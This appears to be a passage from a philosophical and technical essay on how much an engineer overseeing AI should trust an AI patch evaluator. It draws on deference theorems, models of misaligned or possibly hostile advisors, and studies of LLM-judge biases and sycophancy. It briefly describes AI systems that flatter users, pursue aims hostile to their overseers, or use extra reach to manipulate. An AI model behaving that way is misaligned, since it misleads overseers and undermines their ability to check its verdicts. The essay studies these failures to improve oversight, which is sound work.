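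The theorems also assume that there are only finitely many possibilities. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, showed that without this restriction people can totally trust an expert and still do better by deciding for themselves. In his example, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. If this takes five tosses, for example, the expert learns only that it takes at least five. A novice can totally trust this expert, who chooses from an endless list of bets, the first paying 2 if there is more than one toss, the second paying 4 if there are more than two, and so on. When there are five tosses, she may choose the fifth bet, which pays only if there are more than five, since no other bet is better given what she knows. If she always chooses this way, she wins nothing however the coin lands, whereas the novice would have some chance of winning with any bet picked in advance.

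Weatherson also found the reverse case, in which someone would hand over any decision but doesn't totally trust the expert. The trust fails only if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. He argues that infinite models are sometimes the better idealisation even though people are finite, because someone thinking about a circle isn't thinking about a polygon with a great many sides. But he accepts that models with unlimited payoffs may not be useful. An engineer who has to approve or block one patch has two options and a limited amount to lose, so the finite theorems should be good enough for her decision.

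### Trust on some questions only

Most deference is local, meaning that it covers some questions and not others. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom nobody lets decide when to throw out old bananas. They define local trust by applying Total Trust only to quantities that the answer to a given question determines. An engineer might totally trust an evaluator about whether a program leaks memory but not trust it at all about whether customers will like the program. The link with accuracy holds for each quantity separately, so it also holds for local trust. They proved that anyone who would let an advisor make every decision that depends on a question must totally trust the advisor about that question. They conjectured the converse but did not prove it.

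Local trust can be much looser than Reflection even when the expert has no self-doubt. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone who is 50% confident of rain will soon be offered a bet that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. The expert's credence in rain is either 60% or 40%. She thinks he is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if his credence is 60% and certainly won't if it is 40%. She should let him decide whether to bet for her, whatever the price, even though she disagrees with both of his possible credences. At 50p, for example, she would expect to break even on her own, whereas he would buy the bet only if it was going to rain, for an average gain of 25p.

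She could often do even better by asking for his credence and deciding for herself. At a price of 90p he would never buy, but if he said 60% she would buy and make 10p. Total Trust compares handing over a decision with making it before hearing the advisor's opinion. An overseer who totally trusts an evaluator may therefore still have good reason to read the verdict and correct it, provided she actually knows how the evaluator tends to go wrong.

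### The patch and the exposed server

In the patch case, the evaluator's first verdict amounts to a 95% probability that the patch is safe. The engineer, who knows about the server, uses the evaluator's conditional opinion and arrives at 83%. Let X be 1 if the patch is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let t be 95%. She knows that the evaluator's estimate of X is at least t, but her own is lower, so she doesn't totally trust the verdict.

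This doesn't come from poor judgment on the evaluator's part, since the engineer adopted the evaluator's judgment as her own. Dorst and colleagues also prove that a person can totally trust an advisor only if her credences are a weighted average of the ones she thinks the advisor might have. (A further condition rules out advisors like the one with the cups.) The engineer has seen the verdict, so the only credence in "safe" that she thinks the evaluator might have is 95%. Any weighted average would therefore also be 95%, but her own credence is 83%.

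Whether the failure matters depends on the decision. Suppose installing the patch is worth 1 if it is safe and −9 if it does harm, and leaving it out is worth 0. At a 95% probability of safety, the expected value of installing it is 0.5, so the evaluator would install it. At 83%, the expected value is about −0.7, so the engineer should not let that verdict decide. But if harm were worth only −2, installing the patch would have a positive expected value at either probability, and she would lose nothing by leaving the choice to the evaluator.

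The overseer may be able to trust the evaluator again once it has taken the server into account. Suppose she hasn't yet told it about the server, and thinks that when she does, it is equally likely to answer 75% or 91%, which average to her own 83%. If she also thinks the patch is 75% likely to be safe if it answers 75%, and 91% likely if it answers 91%, then she totally trusts its second verdict about safety. If harm counts as a loss of 9, the evaluator would block the patch at 75% and install it at 91%, where the expected value is 0.1. Before she hears the second verdict, deferring to it therefore has an expected value of 0.05, compared with 0 for refusing the patch. She gains nothing by asking again if she expects the evaluator to answer 95% whatever she tells it.

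### When the advisor has other aims

All of this assumes that the advisor pursues the aims of the person who defers, but an AI system may not. Herrmann and colleagues therefore consider how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how well its values align with those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning which problems and options are open to it.

They first asked what it would take for someone to let such an agent make every decision. They assumed that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, which excludes modest experts like Bob. They proved that if a person would let the agent decide everything, she must agree with its preferences once she learns its beliefs and aims. If she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must strictly prefer it too.

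The condition is so strict because a single disagreement is enough to break it. Suppose that, if she knew what the agent believed and wanted, she would prefer A where it prefers B. Herrmann and colleagues construct a choice between A and B that matters only if the agent has those beliefs and aims. If it does, it picks B, which she considers worse. Delegating every decision would include delegating this one, so she can't be willing to do that unless she and the agent are nearly perfectly aligned.

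People rarely delegate on those terms. They use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because they know roughly what the adviser will be deciding. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Its owner can open it and receive what is inside, or leave it shut and receive nothing. On her own she would open it, for an average of 2. An adviser has learned one of the two values that are not in the box. If he shared her aims, he would use this to raise the average to 2.33. But half the time he chooses as if opening the box were worth 4 more than it is, and the other half as if it were worth 3 less. With those biases the average falls to 1.92, so she should keep the decision.

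If the bias had been smaller, she should have delegated. Suppose the adviser gets a private bonus of 0.5 whenever the box is opened. His aims still differ from hers, but here the bonus never changes his choice. After ruling out one value, he expects the box to be worth 5.5, 1.5 or −1, and adding 0.5 to any of these leaves it on the same side of zero, so she gets the full 2.33. The bonus would harm her only if he expected a box to be worth slightly less than zero. She can check that this won't happen if she delegates only boxes of this kind, but not if she delegates every decision.

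The decision is harder when the overseer doesn't know which way the AI leans. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which a designer acts on the report of an AI that knows the true probabilities but may want either to help or to hurt. One of its examples is whether to recommend a heart operation. In a simple version, the designer faces two options, and the right one wins her £1 while the wrong one loses her £1. If she lets the AI choose, a friend will always pick the right option and an enemy will always pick the wrong one. If she would choose correctly 80% of the time on her own, she should let the AI choose only if she is more than 80% sure that it is a friend. So the better her own judgment is, the surer she needs to be of the AI's aims. Greater accuracy on the AI's part doesn't remove this need, because it makes an enemy more dangerous.

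Reach can strengthen or weaken the case for deferring. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a person and an agent have the same beliefs and aims, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those plus two better ones. If each of them faces one of their available boxes at random, she averages 0.67 and he averages 1.9. He could charge her 1 for every box and she would still do better by deferring to him. But an AI system's extra options might include sophisticated manipulation, and it might enter high-stakes negotiations that a person would never have entered. An evaluator that can only approve or block patches has little reach. If the company also lets it rewrite patches or change the server's settings, its record as a reviewer becomes a poor guide to how well it will do.

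### Evaluators without fixed aims

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have definite probabilities and aims, and always choose the option with the highest expected utility. They admit that this is rarely true in practice, especially of neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or change with the context. For instance, Liao and colleagues' judge changed its verdict when given a longer rulebook, so it is hard to say what fixed standard it was applying.

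They defend the assumption in two ways. First, people can use the ideal case as a benchmark and adjust for their own limitations. Second, if handing over every decision requires nearly perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and its beliefs and aims are visible, the problem can only be harder with an opaque system.

The second argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The proof assumes that an agent with a preference in one problem will act on it in another problem constructed for the proof. An agent with shifting preferences might not, though that doesn't justify trusting it with everything. The assumption of stable preferences matters more for the encouraging results about limited delegation. The owner of the box could tell that a bonus of 0.5 was harmless because she knew how the adviser would choose in each case. If his choices also depended on how the question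 was worded, he could still make a harmful choice after she had checked every box.

The overseer can compare average payoffs without knowing what the agent believes or wants, though. She only needs to know how often it makes each choice in each circumstance, which she could learn from a good record of similar decisions. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error, letting the agent decide some cases and comparing the results with their own. They add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because the errors may be too harmful to risk.

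## Should the overseer's own reasons still count?

An engineer who has decided to trust an AI evaluator on patches still has the reasons she had before consulting it. She may have read the code and thought one function looked fragile, and she remembers the meeting about the exposed server. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with these reasons once she knows the evaluator's verdict. Preemption is the view that an authority's opinion replaces one's own reasons. On the total evidence view, she should weigh the authority's opinion together with her own reasons, even if the authority's opinion gets most of the weight.

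### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain how an authority can give people reasons to act. Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. On her account, which Ward (2016) examines in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, the fact that an authority believes something replaces all one's other reasons for or against believing it. Arnon Keren has defended a similar view. Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, criticises the view and describes it as holding that an authority's testimony differs in kind from most people's, because it gives us a preemptive reason rather than evidence.

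Raz and Zagzebski argue from track records that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by always following it. Whenever your own reasons lead you to depart from its opinion, you replace a more reliable opinion with a less reliable one.

Suppose an evaluator and an engineer each classify 100 patches as safe or harmful. The evaluator gets 90 right, the engineer gets 75 right, and they disagree about 25. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the evaluator must be right in 20 and the engineer in 5. If the engineer overrules the evaluator in ten of the disagreements, with no way of telling when she is right, she should expect to gain two correct answers and lose eight, which would lower the final score from 90 to 84.

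But she may be able to tell which disagreements she is right about. Suppose she had information that the evaluator lacked in only the five disagreements where she was right. Overruling it in only those five would raise the score to 95. The track-record argument is sound for an overseer who can't pick out the exceptions, but private information is one thing that might help her do so.

Ward raises a different objection, that belief comes in degrees. An authority's belief may be much more likely to be true than my conflicting guess and still not be likely enough to act on. He gives the example of an English murder trial, *R v Dallagher*, in which a witness said he was "absolutely convinced" that a mark on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. The judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. Later tests found that DNA in the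 mark was not Dallagher's, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The witness may well have known more about ear prints than any juror, but nobody had shown that the method justified his confidence.

An overseer can set aside her own reading of the code without adopting the evaluator's probabilities. If 10% of the patches it rates as 5% likely to be harmful turn out to be harmful, she should assign such patches a 10% chance of harm. She would still rely entirely on the evaluator to tell patches apart, but would use its track record to decide how likely each one is to be harmful.

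### Evidence that the authority has already weighed

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption with an argument that doesn't depend on counting successes. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the idea that two events either are or are not simultaneous. Her everyday experience seems to show that he was wrong. But Einstein almost certainly took everyday experience into account, and he was far better than Sara at working out what it shows about physics. If she adds her experience to his opinion, her credence will differ at least slightly from his. She should expect that difference to be a mistake, because she would be counting evidence he had already counted, or misjudging how much it matters.

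This makes preemption a case of what philosophers call undercutting defeat. Suppose that some widgets look red to Fred, and then a colleague tells him that they are under a red light. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer tell from how they look. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief undercuts a layperson's evidence in the same way, because the layperson has reason to think that the belief came from a better evaluation of the same evidence.

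According to Grundmann, the argument works only when the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside his field, or that the evidence in this case allows more than one rational response. He thinks these conditions usually hold when laypeople listen to experts. But people overseeing AI systems often know things that an evaluator doesn't.

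Under this version of preemption, the engineer should stop relying on her impression that a function looked fragile, because the evaluator read the same code, but the plan to move the program to an exposed server still counts, because the evaluator never received it.

### Weighing everything together

Defenders of the total evidence view, including Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, think that an authority's opinion is strong evidence but still only evidence. British courts officially take this position. Ward describes *Davie v Edinburgh Corporation*, in which homeowners claimed that blasting for a sewer had cracked their houses. An engineer testified, using a published formula, that the explosions were too far from one house to have damaged it. The judge found for the homeowner anyway, because the cracks had appeared when the blasting took place. The defendants appealed,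 arguing that the judge had no right to reject expert evidence that no other expert had contradicted, but they lost.

A preemptionist could accept this result. The formula accounted for distance and the weight of explosives, but not for when the cracks appeared. Only one relevant experiment seems to have supported it, on a building probably sturdier than the homeowner's bungalow. The judge used evidence that the engineer's calculation left out, rather than trying to improve on the calculation itself.

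The two views differ more clearly when the layperson's reasons add nothing to the authority's. Critics of preemption, including Jäger and Dormandy, object that it cuts people off from good grounds for their beliefs. A doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis and stops thinking about the symptoms will have nothing to fall back on if the AI proves faulty. Some preemptionists reply that trusting someone involves lowering one's guard, and so giving up one's own reasons even as a backup. Jäger argues in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* that this reply fails. It does seem too strong, since an engineer can rely on a colleague's review and still keep her own notes.

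Grundmann can allow her to keep the notes. On his view, she still has her preempted reasons but can't use them to settle the question while she has the expert's opinion. She can also practise with them by working out what she would have concluded and comparing it with the expert's answer. If she regularly reaches the expert's answer on her own, he says, she has become an expert herself.

### Absurd verdicts

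If an authority's opinion replaces all of a person's own reasons, the person seems to have no grounds for rejecting an absurd opinion. Lackey makes this objection, and Elga's example of a forecast of eggplants raises the same problem. In Zagzebski's version, a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority.

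Grundmann thinks this reply fails, because the patient's grounds for demoting the physician are the medical opinions she was supposed to set aside. In the same way, Fred can't show that there is no red light by pointing out how red the widgets look. Grundmann argues instead that an expert preempts only reasons from the expert's own field. The patient can still reason that she would have heard about it if doctors prescribed pills in such quantities. Someone whose friend calculates that each diner owes €450 of a €242 bill can object that a part can't be larger than the whole. And someone can doubt a meteorologist who predicts that potatoes will rain from the sky, because physics makes that very unlikely.

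He goes through eight absurd judgments and finds that people could reject six of them on such grounds in any version of the case. The pills are one of the two exceptions. He accepts that it might be rational for the patient to believe the physician if she lived in a community with no access to other medical opinions. He finds this tolerable because people who reject whatever sounds absurd will also reject surprising truths. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let her switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people in experiments don't switch.

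His position is strongest when the layperson is nearly certain that the other person is an expert. He concedes in a footnote that weaker evidence of expertise only partly cancels her own reasons, and an overseer usually has only this weaker evidence about an AI evaluator. Suppose, as before, that the engineer tells the evaluator about the exposed server and the evaluator's estimate of the probability of harm falls to 0.1%. She thinks there was a 5% chance that it would misread her message, and that a misreading would lead to such a fall half the time, but a correct reading only once in a hundred times. On these invented figures, the chance that it misread her is now about 72%.

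She got the "once in a hundred times" from her own understanding of servers, which a strict preemptionist would not let her use. But ignoring that understanding would be odd when it bears on whether the evaluator is working properly. The better lesson from Grundmann is that she should be modest about her estimate. If she thought a correct reading would lead to such a fall one time in five, the chance of a misreading would be only about 12%.

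### Four reasons to withhold deference

Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* applies this debate to AI systems. He thinks some of them are reliable enough to count as authorities, but that preemption is even riskier with them than with people. Users who know a system has an excellent record may assume it has already considered whatever they know. He also says AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that lets people notice when a human expert is struggling. This is too sweeping, since the DeepMind fact-checker's repeated runs disagreed more often on sentences it got wrong. But someone who saw only the final rating wouldn't see that disagreement.

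Lange proposes that users should defer to an AI authority by default, and withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

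He presents this as a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is added to the user's reasons instead of replacing them. In practice, a rule of deferring except in listed situations is close to Grundmann's restricted preemption. Both make an exception for evidence that the authority has not seen, and the engineer would behave much the same under either.

The exception for unconsidered reasons could easily let a poor judge override the evaluator too often. An overseer nearly always knows something the evaluator was never told, such as who wrote the patch or what happened to the last one. The exception doesn't require this information to be important or the overseer to be good at interpreting it, so if read literally, it could suspend deference on almost every patch.

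How the user responds when the exception applies matters more than how often it applies. Lange says that she can either prompt the AI for an updated assessment or weigh her own reasoning against its conclusion. These options are very different for someone who judges badly. If she asks again, she contributes a fact and the evaluator judges what it means, in line with Elga's guru formula. If she weighs the fact herself, her poor judgment affects the result. She should therefore ask again whenever she can, and when she can't, she needs to know how far to trust her own reading.

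### How much weight should her reading get?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what is at stake. It uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio becomes adding the ratio's logarithm. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose that the evaluator's verdict is sound given the information it has, and that the overseer has private information on every patch. The true weight of her information is the amount she should add to the evaluator's log odds. Over many patches this weight averages zero, because the information is as often reassuring as alarming, and its variance (its average squared distance from zero) is 1. She can't see the true weight. She has only her own reading of it, which contains an independent error with a variance of 2.25, so the error varies more than the weight itself.

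If she multiplies her reading by some fraction k before adding it to the evaluator's log odds, the average squared error is

(1 − k)² + 2.25k².

The error is 1 if she ignores her private information (k = 0) and 2.25 if she trusts it completely (k = 1). It is lowest, at 0.69, when k is about 0.31. Any k between 0 and about 0.62 gives a smaller error than ignoring the information.

The track-record argument is therefore right about someone who gives her own reading full weight, but it wrongly treats every mixture as a loss. A small enough weight on her reading will help as long as the reading contains some truth and is independent of the evaluator's errors. Full weight is better than ignoring the information only if the variance of her errors is less than 1, the variance of the true weight.

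In the patch example, the evaluator gave a 5% probability of harm before it had information about the server, and the overseer thought the server multiplied the odds by 20. Giving her judgment full weight would raise the probability to 51%. If she gives it a weight of 0.31, she multiplies the odds by only about 2.5, and the probability rises to 12%. This is much closer than 5% or 51% to the 17% that the evaluator gave once it had information about the server. Using 12% instead of 5% can also change her decision. If harm would be nine times as bad as a safe patch is good, she should install the patch only when the probability of harm is below 10%, so she would install it at 5% but not at 12%.

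All of this assumes that she is as likely to exaggerate a danger as to understate it. If she leans one way by a constant amount b, the error becomes (1 − k)² + (2.25 + b²)k², and the range of useful weights shrinks.

| Constant bias in her reading | Error at full weight | Best weight | Error at best weight | Weights that beat ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.25 | 0.31 | 0.69 | below 0.62 |
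| **1** | 3.25 | 0.24 | 0.76 | below 0.47 |
| **2** | 6.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 | below 0.28 |

A bias of 1 towards danger means she typically overstates the odds of harm by a factor of about 2.7, and a bias of 2 by about 7.4. She could subtract the bias if she knew its size, but to learn that she would need a record of earlier readings and how the patches turned out.

Without such a record, she will probably choose too large a weight. Grundmann cites work by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning which suggests that incompetent people tend to be unaware of their incompetence. An overseer who gave her reading a weight of 0.8, thinking she was being humble, would have an error of 1.48 even with no bias, and would do better to ignore what she knew. If she could instead pass the information to the evaluator, and it read the true weight with an error variance of 0.25, adding its reading in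 full would reduce the error to 0.25, far lower than she could achieve on her own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The weighting model also assumes that all her information is new to the evaluator, but often some of it isn't. In *R v Weighman*, which Ward also discusses, a forensic scientist testified that similarities between the defendant and a person on security-camera footage strongly supported the view that they were the same person. The jurors had seen the footage too, and the appeal judges counted this alongside the scientist's evidence when they ruled that there was enough evidence to convict. But the jurors would have been looking at the same facial features as the scientist, so their impression could not make his evidence stronger.

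*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how overconfident a doctor can become by treating an AI's agreement as independent confirmation. One person in a thousand has a certain disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags her, she has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag her using independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if they look at the same scan and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds nothing, and the chance is still 6.5%.

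Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. To study its effects, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of clues about some unknown quantity, each with an independent error. The person averages her clues and the AI averages its own. She then combines the two averages as if they had no clues in common. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

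The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so a more precise estimate has less error. Write p for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h for the precision of the person's clues and a for that of the AI's. The person's expected squared error is 1/(p + h) without the AI's signal, and with it

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

The first term is what the error would be if the clues were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. If she already knows less than half of the AI's clues, its signal always helps, because it contains more new evidence than old. If she already knows more than half, the signal helps only when a is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1), and hurts when a is smaller.

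The table gives the expected errors when p and h are both 1 and the overlap is 67%, a case the researchers also plot. The last column is for a person who knows exactly how the two sets of clues overlap.

| Precision of the AI's clues | Person alone | AI alone | Person who neglects the overlap | Person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| **0.9** | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
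| **1.3** | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

With the weakest AI, the person who neglects the overlap does slightly worse than she would alone, even though the AI gave her new and accurate information. With the middle one, she does better than either would alone. With the strongest, she should leave the answer to the AI, because her adjustments make it worse. The harm in the first row is small, but at an overlap of 85% her error can rise from 0.50 to about 0.54. With p and h both at 1, once the overlap passes 75%, she and the AI together never do better than the more accurate of the two would alone, however weak or strong the AI is.

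Some of this has support outside the model. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in certain cases. They also conclude that as AI improves, relying on it alone eventually becomes the best policy, but this holds only if people never learn to allow for the overlap. A person who allowed for it correctly would never do worse by also using her own clues.

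In this model, a more capable AI differs only in having more clues, and both the AI and the overseer average their clues perfectly. The model therefore describes an AI with better evidence, not one with better judgment. If an overseer misreads her evidence as well as neglecting overlap, the model may understate the harm she could do by mixing her view with the evaluator's.

The engineer can avoid counting evidence twice if she adds only what the evaluator didn't have. For the patch, she can check that none of the files and messages the evaluator received mentions the server. But she has no way to look through what it learned in training, so she can't be sure that its 5% estimate entirely leaves out the risk from exposed servers.

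## Can a learned evaluator's judgment be separated from its evidence?

Elga's guru formula assumes that the evaluator has a way of judging that would stay the same if the engineer added X, the fact about the exposed server, to its evidence. A good weather forecaster probably has one, but a learned evaluator may not.

A learned evaluator takes an input and returns a score or a piece of text, so the engineer can't give it a fact without changing the input. If she adds that the program will run on an exposed server, the evaluator receives a longer text, partly in her words and perhaps unlike anything in its training. It may judge less well from this text than from the original, even though it contains more information, as Liao and colleagues' judge did when it received a longer rulebook.

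"The evaluator's opinion given X" has a definite meaning only if two conditions hold. First, different fair wordings of X must get about the same answer, or the evaluator will have a separate opinion for each wording. Second, its answers to inputs with different facts must fit together as the conditional opinions of a single judge. Learned evaluators often fail one or both conditions, and an overseer who doesn't know this will mistake a change in the score for a response to her evidence.

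### Tone, length and position

In most training data, good answers share features that don't make them good. If careful answers are usually longer, a network can predict the labels partly from length, and training won't correct this unless the data also contain enough long, bad answers.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured such effects in fifteen judges. Seven were language models that explained their verdicts. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Each judge compared two answers to the same question, one of them known to be better. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, for example swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, or rewriting one in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. A judge may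 also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt again, so the researchers sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the changes that occurred on repetition.

The best-known bias of language-model judges, sensitivity to the order of the answers, has almost disappeared from the current ones, though all eight typed decision models have it. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in every 100, beyond chance, for the two language models from 2024, but at most 6 for the five from 2026. Both kinds of judge are still sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. For the 2026 language models, changes of tone and length lowered average accuracy on questions with definite answers from 94–98% to 77–84%.

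An overseer can't correct for length bias by assuming that evaluators like long answers. All five of the 2026 language models marked down a better answer when it contained padding, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that the direction of the bias depends on the model family. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, three judges favoured the longer answer, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while a Claude model scored −0.12 and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found judges that assess images as well as text even more vulnerable to length than to order. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports, as a known bias that it doesn't measure itself, that judges also reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

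Suppose the coding agent describes the same patch twice, once in neutral language and once in worried language about how slow the program has become. The evaluator rates the patch as riskier when it is given the second description. The engineer would naturally conclude that the second description revealed a fault, and might spend an afternoon looking for it.

When an evaluator gives a probability with its verdict, a low probability is a useful warning to the overseer. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone, or an invented citation attached to the better answer, also reversed confident verdicts, and the better-calibrated models were not less biased.

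A bias can also look like skill. Typed decision models tended to mark down an answer with an invented citation. Their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one, so someone who tested only the first arrangement would think the models had become better judges. The researchers allow that distrust of a made-up citation may be sound, and that the emotional rewrites may have made some answers less clear, so not all of these effects are necessarily errors.

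### Agreement with the person who supplies the fact

When the engineer tells the evaluator about the server, she usually also reveals her opinion of it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift towards a user's views more than the user's evidence justifies. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree.

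Automated judges can introduce the same pressure without any human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had a language model write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention agreement, but the criteria for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

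In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared how models treat the same argument in a conversation and in a formal evaluation. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then obtained a different answer, with reasoning, from another model. They either presented this rival answer as the user's reply or put the two answers side by side and asked the model to choose. GPT-4.1 adopted the rival answer 36.2% of the time when it was presented as the user's reply and 26.5% of the time when it was one of two options. On questions that GPT-4.1 had originally got right, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. Seven of the eight models showed this pattern, and GPT-4o mini showed the reverse.

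The user also didn't need good reasons to change the models' answers. A reply with only "The answer should be C", or whichever letter applied, changed them 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for a complete chain of reasoning in a more formal style. The bare assertion was also a poor way to correct mistakes. Comparing positions side by side gave the best balance of good changes over bad ones, so an overseer has reason to put her objection to the evaluator in a new session, as one of two positions to assess.

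These were models from 2024 and 2025. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four newer ones and questioned whether a desire to please explains much of this behaviour. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer to questions the models had answered correctly. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often than either when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer, rather than the user, made little difference. On this evidence, asking an evaluator for its frank and confidential view is unlikely to help, because the errors come from how much weight it gives to claims in its input.

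A model can also resist the user for the wrong reason. In another of their experiments, half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was mostly just less likely to follow any suggestion, including ones it should have followed. Instructions that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to good sources.

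An evaluator's judgment also depends on how the overseer phrases her request. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed belief moves when the user's apparent belief moves, after screening out prompts that contained new evidence. A score of 20 means that the model moves about a fifth as far as the user, measured in log odds. In conversation, current flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the belief for granted, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. An engineer who writes "List the ways outsiders could exploit this dangerous patch" should therefore expect less resistance than one who asks whether the patch is dangerous.

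Agreement can mislead people because it feels like confirmation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that it can mislead even a perfect Bayesian reasoner. If a chatbot selects its examples on the assumption that the reasoner's hypothesis is true, and she treats them as independent evidence, she becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

The engineer estimated a 51% probability of harm. Suppose she tells the evaluator this and it agrees that the patch is dangerous. If it were twice as likely to agree when the patch was harmful as when it was harmless, its agreement would double the odds and raise her estimate to 68%. If it would have agreed whether or not the patch was harmful, her estimate should stay at 51%.

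### Probabilities that do not fit together

An evaluator might ignore both tone and opinion and still respond to facts in a way that no set of probabilities could justify. A language model generates each number in response to one text, and ordinary training doesn't force its answers to different texts to be consistent with each other.

One check uses the law of total probability. In the patch example, the probability of harm was 17.4% if the server was exposed and 3.4% if it was not, and 11.5% of such patches ran on exposed servers. The overall probability has to be the weighted average:

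0.115 × 17.4% + 0.885 × 3.4% ≈ 5%.

Now suppose an evaluator gives 5% overall, 17% if the server is exposed and 8% if it isn't. No weighted average of 17% and 8% equals 5%, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong. The engineer can see this without knowing anything about servers.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this law to seven frontier models and found that the most coherent was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Persistent failures were specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the model reasoned. They also tended to occur with less accurate answers, so the check is useful even to someone who cares only about accuracy.

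*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' updates with Bayes' rule. The researchers asked each model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. The first three answers determine what the fourth should be. On tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end, the typical gap between the fourth answer and the value it should have had was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A 27-point gap would be enough to turn the 17% implied by the evaluator's own figures into 44%.

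The wording of a fact can matter too. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short scenarios, then added a sentence that should make some conclusion more or less likely. The sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the added sentences moved the probabilities in the right direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. In 13 of the 15, the hearsay wording reduced this shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

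Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but in several of the models hearsay also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often, which a simple discount wouldn't do. Jhang makes no claim about how far the probabilities should have moved, because the scenarios were labeled only for direction.

An incoherent evaluator is a problem for an engineer who hopes to keep the server plan secret by asking a hypothetical question. Its answer to "suppose the server is exposed" may differ from its answer to "the server is exposed", and she has no obvious reason to treat either as its real opinion.

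Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update, but that reasoning at length and running code drastically improved their performance. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in an artificial world of invented proteins, and with tools they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. Size also seems to help, as *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated more coherently. Botas and colleagues had two language models rate the support that a text expressed for a claim and for its negation, and the sum of the two ratings differed from 1 by only 0.029 on average.

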